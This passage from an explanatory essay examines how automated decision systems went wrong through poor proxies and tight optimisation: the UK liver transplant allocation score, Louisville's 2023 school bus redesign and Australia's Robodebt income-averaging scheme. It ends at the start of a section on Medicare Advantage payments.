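The developers chose the five-year limit because of the data they had. In *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues quote the developers' explanation that five years of follow-up was "readily available" and longer follow-up was not. These critics, who study how predictions are used in decisions about people, see the same error as in the American health-risk score, whose developers also predicted a convenient quantity instead of the one they wanted.

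Narayanan and colleagues also point out that about 85% of recipients survive for five years, so predicted survival with a transplant is roughly four and a half years for most groups of patients. If that term hardly varies, the score is close to a constant minus the patient's expected survival without a transplant, and a formula meant to balance need against utility ranks people mostly by need. They find this ironic because predicting survival after surgery was supposed to be the new system's main advantage.

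### Is the age effect a mistake?

That depends on which of the scheme's two aims comes first. If the aim is to maximise years of life, the five-year limit is a large misspecification. If it is to prevent deaths on the waiting list, the ranking is much easier to defend, since a patient with nine months to live should come before one with more than two years. After the scheme began, death rates on the list became similar across age groups, which suggests that older patients had previously been at a disadvantage.

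The defence based on need holds only if the predictions are right, however, and some of the modelling study's results are hard to accept. Some older patients with a UKELD below 49, the minimum for a transplant, could score high enough that they would probably receive an offer. Many younger patients needed a UKELD above 60, which indicates very urgent disease, to reach the same score. The study also found that allocation in the United States and in Eurotransplant, a group of European countries that share organs, did not prioritise patients by age.

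Waiting-list records are poor evidence of how long patients would live without a transplant. Doctors try to operate on patients who are getting worse, and nobody can then observe how long those patients would have lived otherwise. If doctors operated on deteriorating young patients more often than deteriorating old ones, the remaining records could make youth look safer than it is. Statisticians can correct for this only partly. According to the modelling study, biases in waiting-list data and the short follow-up might limit the accuracy of the predicted benefits.

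In 2015, years before the scheme started, a patient group raised the problem with the limit through official channels. In a submission to the developers, which Narayanan and colleagues reproduce, the group said that counting only five years "diminishes the benefits for younger patients". It also argued that the model did not account for how a long wait affects a young person's career and family. Narayanan and colleagues say it is unclear why the agency didn't act on this in 2018 or when it revised the score in 2022. They suspect the developers may not have realised how strong the effect was.

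The score came to public attention in November 2023 through a Financial Times investigation, which Narayanan and colleagues summarise. The investigation told the story of Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis and other genetic conditions, who had discovered by accident that the score existed. Her liver doctors knew little about it, and health service staff repeatedly told her that she wouldn't understand it. There was no appeals process. She eventually learned how age affected her score from a web calculator built by Ewen Harrison, a surgeon and data scientist who also signed the Lancet letter.

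In the same investigation, Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, said that nobody under 45 could score high enough for priority, however ill they were. The agency replied that over three financial years, 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received a transplant through the score and another 285 by other routes.

The reply shows that "impossible" was wrong, but finding out whether young patients face a disadvantage would require comparing them with equally ill older patients. It also shows that young patients rely heavily on the rest of the system, since 68% of these 418 recipients got their liver outside the score. PSC Support represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a bile duct disease often diagnosed in people's twenties or thirties. Its *NLOS Review* (2025) page carries a joint submission from several patient charities. In a later statement, PSC Support called the centres'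 control over livers from circulatory-death donors a "lifeline" because it lets doctors help patients whom the national ranking leaves waiting.

Waiting times changed in the way the critics describe. Before the scheme, people aged 26 to 39 waited 172 days on average, about 40 days longer than those over 60, according to BBC figures reported by TechInformed. The gap later grew to at least 156 days. Neither the score nor a count of deaths includes the months of illness, lost work or postponed plans for a family that a longer wait can bring, even without a higher risk of death.

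Narayanan and colleagues accept that a health service needs some systematic rule, because decisions must be quick and thousands of people may have a claim. They also think it useful that automation forces officials to state their criteria, since people can then debate them. But they object that a formula makes some values easier to include than others. Years of life are easy to add up, whereas no committee wants to set a penalty for drinking or a bonus for a disease present since birth, although many people feel that such things matter. Narayanan and colleagues would accept maximising years of life if the public had chosen that policy, but they object to adopting it because it is convenient to calculate.

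### Cancer that seemed to prolong life

In their letter, Attia and colleagues calculated scores for simulated patients with chronic liver disease, then gave the same patients liver cancer and left everything else unchanged. The added cancer made an offer of a liver less likely, because the formula predicted that these patients would live longer without a transplant. The median relative effect on survival, where 1 would mean no difference, was 2.08 for a small tumour, 1.49 for a large tumour and 2.07 for several tumours.

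Patients with and without cancer tend to join the transplant list for different reasons. Someone without cancer usually needs a transplant because their liver is failing, while someone with cancer may need one because of the tumour, even if their liver still works fairly well. The average cancer patient on the list may therefore survive longer than the average patient without cancer, but this doesn't mean that having cancer would help a patient whose liver is failing.

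Because the score used separate models for the two groups, each model could look reasonable by itself. Narayanan and colleagues explain that the fault appeared only when someone scored the same patient with both models, and was not visible in the models' coefficients, the weights given to each input. Any outsider with a working calculator for the score can run this test without access to the program's internal workings.

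According to national reports cited by Attia and colleagues, people with cancer rarely received livers through the score in the scheme's first three years, excluding the pandemic suspension. They left the list because of death or deterioration 1.58 times as often as patients with chronic liver disease alone (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 2.06).

One published defence, mentioned in a reader's comment under the essay by Narayanan and colleagues, is that some patients with cancer have more stable livers and do badly after an early transplant because the cancer returns. That could justify giving some of them lower priority, but it can't explain why the same patient should expect to live longer after developing a tumour.

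The agency itself had noticed the shortage of offers. In 2017, before the launch, NHS Blood and Transplant planned regular monitoring, at first every three months, partly to "correct unintended consequences". The monitoring committee raised concern about cancer patients, and in November 2019 the agency's liver advisers agreed to review these patients' access to transplants.

The correction took much longer. A working group recalculated the models with data from 2010 to 2016, which included almost twice as many cancer registrations. By May 2020 its members agreed that the new scores matched clinical opinion for cancer patients but not for everyone else. Patients without cancer had been surviving longer on the list in recent years, and the group thought this might have altered the predictions. The statisticians went back to a larger dataset, from 2006 to 2016.

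The updated score came into use on 4 October 2022, nearly three years after the decision to review cancer patients' access and four and a half years after the launch. The correction took effect across the whole country at once, but the agency first had to agree on a change that wouldn't harm the other patients on the same list.

### A software fault and a deleted factor

The scheme has also had a technical glitch. On 11 September 2019, NHS Blood and Transplant introduced new versions of its kidney and pancreas schemes, and an "unexpected and untested change" entered the liver scheme at the same time. According to the agency's ninety-month review, the change altered how many patients appeared by name when the computer matched a liver to the national list. The agency removed the change on 19 September.

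The fault came from an update meant for other organs, and it affected matching nationwide because every centre relied on the same program. It probably affected few livers, however. Over ninety months the agency offered 6,147 livers from donors after brain death, an average of about 2.2 a day, so roughly 18 would be expected in the eight days the fault lasted. The flaw in the cancer scores was part of the intended design and lasted more than 200 times as long. Such a flaw is harder to notice than a sudden change in the list because it has affected the rankings since the program's launch.

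The models for patients without cancer included whether the patient was in hospital, which the statisticians had found to be a significant predictor. The agency set this factor to zero on 23 May 2023, after discussions in the monitoring committee and a group of senior advisers, so being in hospital no longer affected the score of any patient without cancer. This was five years after the scheme began and more than seven months after the October 2022 update.

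### Has the scheme saved lives?

The strongest evidence for the scheme comes from its first two years. Allen and colleagues found that fewer patients died on the waiting list than before the change (p < 0.0001), and that patients lived longer after joining the list (p = 0.005). Survival after a transplant did not get worse, even though giving livers to sicker people could have led to enough failed operations to cancel out the gains on the list. During those two years, the agency used the score to offer 68% of livers from donors after brain death.

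The longer record is less clear. NHS Blood and Transplant divides the period after March 2018 into yearly groups and compares them with the years before:

| | Before the scheme | After March 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Died or left the list because of deterioration, within one year | 10% to 11% | 6% to 12% |
| Died or left the list because of deterioration, within two years | 12% to 14% | 9% to 14% |

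The best yearly groups did much better than any before the scheme, while the worst did about as badly as before or slightly worse. Covid-19 disrupted transplants during part of this period, so the formula did not necessarily cause the bad years. The share of patients who received a transplant within a year also ranged from 59% to 74% across the groups, and was 61% for those who joined in 2023/24. Survival at 90 days and at one year after a transplant did not change significantly.

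These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the score. In 2018 the agency also replaced regional lists with a national one, which would have helped very sick patients in badly served regions under almost any sensible ranking. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that the national list and a better estimate of need may explain the fall in deaths. Deaths on the list were also declining for most liver diseases before 2018, according to the agency's May 2020 analysis of earlier patients. The simulations by Allen and colleagues avoid some of these problems by applying different rules to the same patients, but their accuracy depends on estimates of how patients would have fared with a treatment they didn't receive.

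Formulas had shaped doctors' judgement for years before the new rule, though critics sometimes write as if a formula had replaced it. One of these formulas, UKELD, came from a statistical analysis of survival on the British waiting list. The reader who commented on the essay made this point, and suggested that its authors objected to the new rule mainly because it had more variables. The reader also noted that MELD, a severity score used abroad that some critics prefer, has its own difficulties with cancer patients.

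The objection is fair, but only up to a point. Narayanan and colleagues themselves describe the old formula, and their argument depends on what the new one predicts. But under the older arrangement, each centre also chose among its own patients and could depart from the formula when it suited one of them badly. That flexibility also meant that two equally sick people could have different chances of a transplant because donors had died in different zones, and that nobody had to account for the result nationally.

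### The 2025 review

NHS Blood and Transplant began a formal review of the scheme in 2024. The British Liver Trust told patients that the review would decide whether to keep the scheme or change it. In their joint submission in April 2025, patient charities asked the agency to have other experts check the calculation and to publish it in a form that patients could follow. On 23 September, officials presented draft recommendations at two webinars advertised by PSC Support, one for charities and the other for patients, donor families and the public.

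The draft proposed major changes. PSC Support's *NLOS* response of 29 September 2025, written to version 11.2 of the report, describes the main ones:

- The score should measure need, using quality of life and more clinical factors than UKELD contains.
- Age should no longer enter the calculation as an unadjusted variable.
- Patients with cancer and variant syndromes should join a single system, with standard extra points for certain diagnoses.
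- Patients should be able to appeal against their priority, and a public tool should let people calculate their scores.
- The scheme should be simpler and easier to revise when evidence changes.

A score based on need would bring the stated purpose closer to what the present formula mostly measures, but it would no longer try to count the decades that a young recipient might gain. The proposal on age should still help younger patients by reducing the advantage that older people get from their shorter predicted survival. If that prediction is accurate, however, correcting for age could lead to more deaths among older patients on the list. Narayanan and colleagues had suggested collecting better data or setting an explicit target for the ages of recipients. Their least preferred option was simply deleting age, because removing a sensitive input often fails to remove the bias.

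Quality of life is similarly hard to score. The charity PSC Support wants the score to reflect the exhaustion and uncertainty of waiting, which a risk of death cannot capture, but it agrees with the review that doctors lack validated tools to measure quality of life in transplant patients. A new questionnaire would be another proxy, and patients and doctors would know that the answers affected who got a liver.

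The plan for a more flexible system responds to past delays. According to PSC Support, the review found that the agency had still not made some agreed adjustments after more than five years. The charity calls such delays unacceptable and says a redesign must have proper resources, including adequate computer systems. Technical limits had delayed at least one earlier proposal, which was to offer livers declined for variant-syndrome patients to named patients with chronic liver disease. An NHS Blood and Transplant working group agreed to the proposal but noted that it needed "significant IT changes" first.

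NHS Blood and Transplant's *Summary from Statistics and Clinical Research* records that by November 2025 the agency's statisticians were studying the likely effects of the review's recommendations. The following month, Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review committee had finished and that implementation would begin. Lisa Mumford, who heads the agency's transplant statistics, and Ian Rowe, who co-wrote the Lancet letter about the cancer scores, are leading the implementation.

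## School buses in Louisville: a timetable optimised without slack

A school district can rearrange much more than a transplant service, because it sets its own bus routes, stops and start times. Jefferson County Public Schools, which serves Louisville and is Kentucky's largest district, changed all three at once in 2023. It was short of drivers, so it hired the company AlphaRoute to redesign its network with an optimising program. Louisville Public Media (2023) reported that the new network had to carry more than 60,000 children with just over 600 drivers.

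The district launched the network on 9 August, the first day of the school year. Many parents called the police about missing children that afternoon, and the last pupil got home just before 10 p.m. The district then cancelled six days of classes, as Blad (2023) reported in *A District’s Bus ‘Disaster’ Highlights a Nationwide Driver Shortage*. Younger pupils returned on 18 August and high school pupils on 21 August, according to WDRB (2023), a local television station.

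### How a route optimiser works

AlphaRoute's software grew out of work in Boston by three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin, who describe their method in *From School Buses to Start Times* (2019). According to INFORMS's *Optimized school bus routing helps school districts design better policies*, the method led to new software from Dynamic Ideas, a company that Bertsimas started. Dynamic Ideas trades as AlphaRoute. The program it ran in Louisville may differ from the published one, but the paper shows how such software works.

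The inputs are pupils' homes, school locations, estimated travel times, bus capacities, and limits on how far pupils walk and how long they ride. The program then works in four steps:

1. It assigns each pupil to a stop within walking distance, using as few stops as possible.
2. For each school, it links the stops into bus runs. It prepares several versions, some with fewer buses and some with shorter rides.
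3. It picks one version per school so that the district as a whole needs as few buses as possible.
4. It joins the runs into a full schedule for each bus.

Planning for the whole district at once has an advantage, because the best routes for one school may tie up a bus that another school needs. In tests, the program did 20% better when it considered the whole district in choosing between two versions of each school's routes.

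If start times can change too, the program looks for the set of times with the lowest total cost:

total cost = Σ c(S, t, S′, t′), summed over pairs of schools

Here c is low if one bus can easily serve school S at time t and school S′ at time t′. Bertsimas and colleagues use this sum as a proxy for the cost of transport, because there are too many combinations of start times to work out full routes for each. The value of c rises with the time a bus spends idle or driving empty between runs. Idle time is wasted if every bus is punctual, but it lets a late bus catch up.

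In Boston, the program found routes that needed 530 buses instead of 650. To ease the transition, the city removed only 50 buses in 2017, leaving 70 more than the new routes required. It still saved almost $5 million a year, and the average ride stayed at about 23 minutes.

### Why Boston withdrew its new start times

Boston's start times dated mostly from 1990, and elementary schools in richer neighbourhoods tended to start later. In December 2017 the city's School Committee unanimously approved a reform that gave priority to pupils' health. The district then used the optimiser to propose new times for all 125 schools. Parents objected, and the district shelved the new times before any school used them.

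K-12 Dive quotes Bertsimas on the objections: "When your kids are affected negatively, it is hard to see the big picture." The program scored each timetable by district-wide totals, which can improve even if some families end up much worse off. The researchers had surveyed parents about their preferred start times, but those preferences don't show how much trouble a change would cause a family that has arranged work and child care around the current schedule. Parents disagreed even within a single school, and raising overall satisfaction slightly required many more buses.

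The protests were an imperfect guide to the public interest too. Schools with more disadvantaged pupils had lower response rates in the survey, and their parents may also have been less able to organise a protest. Some families who objected may have been defending times that already favoured them.

Parents in Boston could tell from the start times how the plan would affect them, but it is much harder to tell from a list of bus routes whether the buses will be late.

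### What Louisville asked for

John Hanlon, who had been chief operating officer of Boston's schools, was AlphaRoute's chief executive when the company redesigned Louisville's routes. Prismatic Services, the consultancy that the district later hired to investigate, describes the project in *An Assessment of the Transportation Program and the Transportation Activities*, published in March 2024.

The district had 731 routes at the end of the 2022–23 school year and was about to let families in west Louisville choose a school closer to home. Staff and AlphaRoute estimated that this change would add 100 to 125 routes, but staff expected to have only about 550 drivers.

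AlphaRoute asked the district to state its objectives and constraints on a form. The district wrote that it wanted more efficiency "in order to improve student experience", and gave later starts for older pupils, less crowded buses and shorter rides as examples. In AlphaRoute's note of the objective, the number of buses became the main proxy for what the district wanted. The note began with "reduce bus count" and included start times, but left out crowding and the length of rides.

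AlphaRoute did lower the maximum number of older pupils per bus, which should have reduced crowding. But it also cut the time allowed for almost everything else:

| Planning assumption | District's answer | AlphaRoute's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Time for each stop | 60 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Additional time for each pupil | 10 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Time at a school before the next run | 5 to 10 minutes | 5 minutes |
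| Arrival before the opening bell | 15 to 20 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Arrival before the dismissal bell | 15 to 20 minutes | 0 minutes |

The district's figures were partly guesses, and it had put question marks after three of them. Some district staff also understood one rule to mean that a bus could arrive 40 minutes after dismissal only in exceptional cases, but AlphaRoute treated this as generally acceptable in its drafts.

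The redesign reduced the number of buses to 554 in the morning and 564 in the afternoon by January 2024. However, the district's buses drove 45% more miles in December 2023 than in December 2022. The auditors thought the main reasons were probably that fewer pupils changed buses at shared depots and that most afternoon runs no longer mirrored the morning ones.

### How one delay reaches three schools

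Suppose a bus run has 12 stops and 48 pupils. By the district's figures, boarding would take 12 × 60 + 48 × 10 = 1,200 seconds, or 20 minutes, compared with 10 minutes by AlphaRoute's. If the district's guesses were right, every such run would take 10 minutes longer than planned.

Suppose one bus serves three schools that start at 7:40, 8:40 and 9:40, Louisville's main start times. It should reach each school five minutes before the bell and spend five minutes unloading. In the tight plan, the next run takes 55 minutes, so the driver has to leave immediately. In the looser plan, the next run takes 45 minutes, so the driver has 10 minutes to spare. The table shows when the bus arrives if its first run is 20 minutes late and, separately, if every run takes 10 minutes longer than planned.

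| School starts | Planned arrival | First run 20 min late, tight plan | First run 20 min late, looser plan | Every run 10 min too long, tight plan | Every run 10 min too long, looser plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7:40 | 7:35 | 7:55 | 7:55 | 7:45 | 7:45 |
| 8:40 | 8:35 | 8:55 | 8:45 | 8:55 | 8:45 |
| 9:40 | 9:35 | 9:55 | 9:35 | 10:05 | 9:45 |

In the tight plan, one delay makes the bus late at all three schools, and small delays on every run add up. In general, if s is the spare time before each run and d is the new delay on run k, the bus reaches school k late by

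L(k) = max(0, L(k − 1) − s) + d(k)

With no slack (s = 0), every delay carries over to the driver's later runs that morning. A program that searches for the fewest buses also tends to pick runs whose estimated times are too short, as in the optimiser's curse.

However, leaving spare time by scheduling each bus for 45 minutes of work instead of 55 would have required about 22% more buses to do the same work. AlphaRoute's July plan used 567 buses, so the number would have risen to about 690, and the district did not have enough drivers for that many.

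The buses' GPS records from 9 August fit this pattern. Of the recorded arrivals, 45% were late at schools starting at 7:40, 74% at those starting at 8:40, and more than 80% at those starting at 9:40. Some of these records may be wrong, because a few depots are close to schools. Delays from earlier runs can't explain most of the lateness at 7:40, when many buses were on their first run. Those runs were probably too long for the time allowed, or too hard for drivers to follow.

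### Data, rollout and staffing

The auditors found serious problems besides the objective and the tight timetable, including poor input data. The district planned seats for all 62,702 eligible pupils because it had no regular count of how many took the bus. Drivers counted only 51,109 riders in December 2023. The state's figure for the previous year was about 50,300, so the low count was not just a result of families giving up on the buses. Planning for the pupils who actually rode could have created some slack without more drivers. Anne Arundel County in Maryland, which used ridership data this way, needed 519 buses for 64,085 eligible pupils.

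Prismatic Services also found that AlphaRoute's plan left out almost all the pupils at two schools. About 1,500 other pupils, whom the district had allowed to stay at their old schools, had no stops.

The rollout left little time to correct these errors. The district had expected most routes in March, but AlphaRoute delivered the final version around 17 July. The contract documents set no delivery date. District leaders had mostly excluded the transport department from the planning, and its coordinators then worked 35 days in a row trying to fix the routes. Drivers received 30 or more pages of directions, instead of the usual 12 or so, and no extra time to practise. Several days before term started, district leaders had a report listing more than 70 schools where they expected buses to be 20 to 30 minutes late.

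A smaller trial might have exposed the problem with less disruption. The district had planned to change the start times of a few schools in August 2022, but it dropped that plan in favour of a district-wide change in 2023.

Staffing made this worse. The district's target was 650 drivers, about 100 more than its staff expected to have. The auditors found no sign that anyone gave the school board this forecast before it approved the new start times.

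### What the company and the district said

AlphaRoute said that someone had added 5,000 stops after it delivered its plan, and that the travel times on some routes did not account for them. Prismatic Services replied that staff had needed to add stops to repair the plan. Its estimates for the omissions add up to almost exactly 5,000. Both accounts can be true, since the missing pupils needed stops and each new stop delayed buses on a tight timetable. Louisville Public Media (2024) reported that Hanlon also disputed the delivery dates and denied that the company had overlooked two schools.

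The district's first explanation was that the new plan had created too steep a learning curve, according to PBS's *Kentucky school district's bus route meltdown draws public outrage, calls for change* (2023). It later accepted nearly all of the auditors' recommendations but objected to how the lead auditor had presented them, according to Louisville Public Media's *Pollio, top JCPS staff send board a formal response to transportation audit* (2024).

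Unfamiliar routes certainly contributed to the chaos. On 18 August, when only the younger pupils were back, the last child got home at 7:43 p.m., which the district called similar to the first day of the previous year. But if inexperience had been the main problem, the buses should have been running on time by the winter. When the auditors surveyed principals in December and early January, 56% of those at the earliest schools said that their last morning bus arrived by the first bell, while none at schools starting at 9:40 or later said so. This suggests that the timetable itself was still causing delays.

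### Where Louisville's buses stand now

Six days after the failed launch, the district ordered routing software from another company, Education Logistics (Edulog), for $242,000 including set-up. The district kept the same start times when schools reopened. Prismatic Services advised against another complete redesign for 2024–25, because a district usually needs at least a year to learn to use routing software well. It recommended smaller changes, such as moving individual schools to a different start time and using depots more.

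Rob Fulk, who became chief operating officer after the launch, told the board that the district no longer left transport staff out of its planning, WHAS11 reported. The district also considered offering fewer pupils a bus. Board member James Craig said before a 2024 vote on the service that the district did not have enough staff to transport every child who wanted a bus.

The 2026–27 school year began on 6 August 2026 with a new Edulog bus-tracking app, which some parents found confusing (Essex, *JCPS parents face first-day frustrations with new bus tracking app*). Later that month the district blamed a mapping error for moving a sixth grader's stop to an unsafe road. It moved the stop back to the family's driveway less than a day after WDRB first reported the family's concerns (Schanie, *JCPS blames mapping error for moving 6th grader's bus stop to unsafe road*).

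## Robodebt in Australia: a wrong rule applied automatically

Unlike the liver score and the Louisville timetable, which came from complicated software, Australia's Robodebt scheme relied on a rule that anyone could check with a pocket calculator. From July 2015 to November 2019, the national government divided a welfare recipient's annual income by 26 and assumed that the person had earned that amount each fortnight. If the person had reported less, the government demanded some of the benefits back.

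The true objective was to recover money people had received without being entitled to it. Averaged income was the proxy for what they had earned in a given fortnight. The scheme used no learned model, prediction or search for the best option, so it isolates the effect of a bad proxy applied to hundreds of thousands of people.

### How averaging creates a debt

Under Australian law, many benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, and recipients report their earnings fortnightly. Employers report earnings to the tax office as a total for the year or for the dates when the person worked there.

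Suppose a worker earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and correctly reports no earnings for the other half. Suppose also that the full benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. (The real rules are more complicated.)

| | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
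| Averaged earnings per fortnight | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit received | none | A$500 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | none | A$50 |

The last figure is 500 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100). The government therefore concludes that it overpaid A$450 in each of 13 fortnights and raises a debt of A$5,850. A 10% recovery fee, which the system often added automatically at first, brings the total to A$6,435, although the worker owes nothing.

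This worker would also look suspicious before any averaging. The tax office recorded earnings of A$26,000, while the benefits agency has none on record, because the worker had no reason to report pay from months without benefits. A search for large discrepancies will tend to pick out people who worked and claimed benefits at different times of year, and averaging is especially inaccurate for them.

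Averaging can also hide a real debt. Under the same rules, someone who claims benefits all year and conceals earnings of A$200 in each of 13 fortnights is overpaid A$650. Averaged over the year, the earnings are A$100 a fortnight, which doesn't reduce the benefit, so no debt appears. Richard Glenn, the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, investigated complaints about the scheme and reported errors in both directions (*Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system*, 2017).

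One complaint closely resembled the worked example. A woman left her job in November 2010, moved away and claimed benefits, but her employer's tax records showed her working there for the whole financial year. The system spread her pay over that year, which helped produce a debt of A$5,874.53 that officials later reduced to zero. Spreading pay evenly could also misstate the income of people with irregular shifts, even when their employment dates were correct. A casual security guard, who said he claimed benefits only when he had no work, confirmed his annual income online because the total was right. He received a debt of A$3,777.43, which also fell to zero after he supplied more detail.

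Students were at particular risk because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide, as the social policy researcher Peter Whiteford pointed out in *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* (The Conversation).

### What automation changed

Governments had compared benefit records with other agencies' income data for decades. Since 2004 the Department of Human Services, which ran the benefits agency Centrelink, had matched its records against employers' reports to the tax office. The matching found about 300,000 discrepancies a year, and staff investigated the 20,000 or so that seemed most likely to be overpayments.

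| | Earlier process | Online system from 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews a year | about 20,000 | about 783,000 planned for 2016–17 |
| Who obtained missing pay records | staff, who could legally require employers to supply them | the recipient |
| When averaging applied | after staff had tried every other way to find actual earnings | when the recipient did not reply, accepted the annual total or left gaps |

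The department began using the new rule in July 2015, before its online system was ready. Staff applied it by hand to 100,000 cases. They no longer asked employers for records, and they averaged the income of anyone who did not reply. The software then let the department treat far more people this way. Glenn noted that the first 100,000 cases were generally higher-risk, so the later expansion may have reached more people who owed nothing.

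Recipients now had to disprove a debt that the government had not established. Some needed payslips from six or seven years earlier, although the tax office told people with simple tax affairs to keep records for only two. Former employers had closed or changed hands. Until January 2017 the first letter did not give the compliance team's telephone number, and some letters went to addresses that people had left years before. A few recipients learned of their debt only when a collection agency contacted them.

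The department's own figures could not show how many debts were false. In its 2015 pilot, 69.6% of reviews ended in a debt, and only about 2% led to an appeal. But those debts were calculated with the new method, and people who couldn't find old payslips had little basis for an appeal. Glenn found that about 20% of people contacted turned out to have no debt, much as under the manual process, and objected to critics calling this an error rate. He was right, but the figure didn't show that the other debts were correct, because it counted people who had explained the discrepancy and left out those who owed nothing but never replied. The department told Glenn it had not modelled how many debts it was likely to overstate.

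### The case for the scheme

The government had reason to want a better system. Staff left most discrepancies uninvestigated because each case took so much work, and some people had been overpaid. According to Murphy's (2021) judgment in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, about 202,000 of the roughly 648,000 people later covered by a class action had debts based largely on payslips, bank statements and other information they had supplied. Glenn also considered it reasonable to ask people to explain a discrepancy.

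The department could have automated the matching and the letters without using averaging, by still asking employers for records when a recipient did not reply. That would have taken staff time, and the savings target left little room for it. The February 2015 briefing to ministers linked 866,857 reviews to savings of about A$1 billion. At the old rate of 20,000 a year, that many reviews would have taken 43 years. The government then announced a wider package that it expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through the new income matching.

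The target also gave officials a reason to resist a safer design. In July 2014, a department lawyer raised concerns about accuracy and suggested that letters mention a possible debt without stating an amount. Jason Ryman, a director developing the Robodebt idea, replied that this "would appear to defeat the purpose", as the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) records.

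### Why warnings did not stop it

The clearest early warnings came from a second ministry, the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy. According to The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*, David Mason, a manager there, wrote in November 2014 that averaging was inconsistent with the law, which required income to be assessed by the fortnight. The ministry's lawyers raised the same concern.

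On 20 February 2015 Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, signed a briefing that warned that the scheme would need a change in the law, and agreed that the two departments should work on that change. By 3 March their draft proposal said that no legislation was needed. It did not mention averaging, and it falsely stated that the way officials assessed income would not change. A Cabinet committee approved the scheme on 25 March.

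The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, intentionally misled Social Services by telling its officials that the scheme would not use averaging. It called this corrupt conduct. It also blamed an unrealistic timetable, pressure on staff to deliver the promised budget measure, and their failure to properly involve the department's lawyers.

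Investigators disagree about Morrison's part. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, concluded that he allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the legal position had reversed. The National Anti-Corruption Commission cleared him of corrupt conduct. It accepted that he had relied on departmental assurances, and noted that the scheme was one of 51 proposals in his portfolio's budget submission. The settlement judgment, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), sets out the Royal Commission's findings at length.

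The Ombudsman's investigation in 2017, which followed hundreds of complaints, was a second chance to stop the scheme. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, intentionally misled the investigation about the scheme's legality. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that this was also corrupt conduct. It referred neither official for prosecution because it did not have enough admissible evidence.

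In his April 2017 report, Glenn accepted that the debts were accurate "based on the information which is available" to the department. He urged officials to reduce the risk of collecting too much, but most of his recommendations concerned clearer letters, better telephone help and support for vulnerable people. The Commonwealth Ombudsman (2019) reported "significant progress" on the recommendations. These changes helped people replace the averaged figure with their real earnings, but the department could still use averaging against anyone who did not do so.

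Recipients also challenged their debts at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions. By the end of May 2017, the tribunal had rejected averaging in about 29 cases. Each decision applied only to one person's debt. The government did not change the rule for everyone else or appeal to a court, which could have decided whether the rule was lawful. Murphy concluded that either step could have avoided the hardship that followed.

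Dishonesty helps explain why the scheme lasted so long, but the debts would have been just as wrong if every official had believed in averaging.

### Refunds and settlements

In September 2019 the government's Solicitor-General advised that parts of the averaging process did not comply with the law. That November, in a test case, the government conceded that a debt it had raised through averaging was invalid.

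| | Amount | People |
|---|---|---|
| Debts unlawfully claimed | at least A$1.763 billion | about 433,000 |
| Money collected on those debts | about A$751 million | about 381,000 |
| Class action settlement approved in 2021 | A$112 million | about 394,000 |
| Class action settlement agreed in 2025 | up to A$548.5 million | about 125,000 registered |

The government cancelled the debts and promised to refund everything it had collected. It could stop using the rule everywhere at once, but reversing the results took much longer. Officials had to work out which debts depended on averaging, and refunds began only in July 2020. The government had returned A$707.9 million by the time of the first settlement, which mainly compensated people for the time they had gone without their money.

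Murphy, who approved the class action settlement, saw little evidence that ministers or officials had actually known the scheme was unlawful, and suspected a "stuff-up" rather than a conspiracy. The Royal Commission then uncovered thousands of documents that the claimants' lawyers had not seen. Two members of the class action used this evidence to try to reopen the case, alleging that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was.

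The 2025 settlement resolved that claim before a court ruled on it, and Beach approved the terms in June 2026. Up to A$475 million of the total is compensation, and the rest covers legal and administrative costs. People who repaid an averaged debt can generally take A$1,750 without proving further loss, or seek more through an individual assessment. The settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt contributed materially to that death. Administrators expect to finish payments by the end of July 2028, almost nine years after the scheme stopped.

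The New Daily's *Robodebt settlement approved* (2026) puts the cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. This figure matches the sum of the cancelled debts and the two settlements, so most of it is money the government had no legal basis to claim.

### Reforms since the Royal Commission

The Australian Government accepted all 56 of the Royal Commission's recommendations, some only in principle. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, by February 2026 the government had implemented the recommendations on budget proposals and on dealing with the Ombudsman, and most of those on government lawyers. The new budget rules address the omission that misled Cabinet in 2015 by requiring each proposal to state whether it needs a change in the law to operate lawfully. Officials must also attach any legal advice on that question. The recommendations on the Ombudsman included a legal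 duty for officials to assist investigations.

That progress report did not cover the Royal Commission's recommendations on automated decisions. The Commission asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automation. Under that framework, departments would explain their systems in plain language, give people a clear way to seek review of decisions, and release their rules and algorithms for independent scrutiny. The Commission also proposed a body to monitor and audit automated decisions.

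Publishing the rules would help outsiders find faults, but might not have stopped Robodebt. Whiteford warned about averaging in 2017, as he recalled in ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*, but the government kept using it for more than two years. The proposed auditor could examine such a system for fairness and technical faults, but the recommendation does not mention a power to halt it.

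## Medicare Advantage: insurers and a national payment formula

Medicare Advantage insurers supply the records that determine how much they are paid, whereas the people Robodebt harmed had little control over the figures used against them.

Medicare is the US government's health insurance for people aged 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities. In traditional Medicare, the government pays doctors and hospitals for each service. People can instead join a private insurer's plan under Medicare Advantage. The Medicare Payment Advisory Commission (MedPAC) advises Congress on Medicare. According to MedPAC's *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), 34.9 million people belonged to Medicare Advantage plans in 2025, or 55% of those eligible, and the plans will cost the government about $615 billion in 2026.

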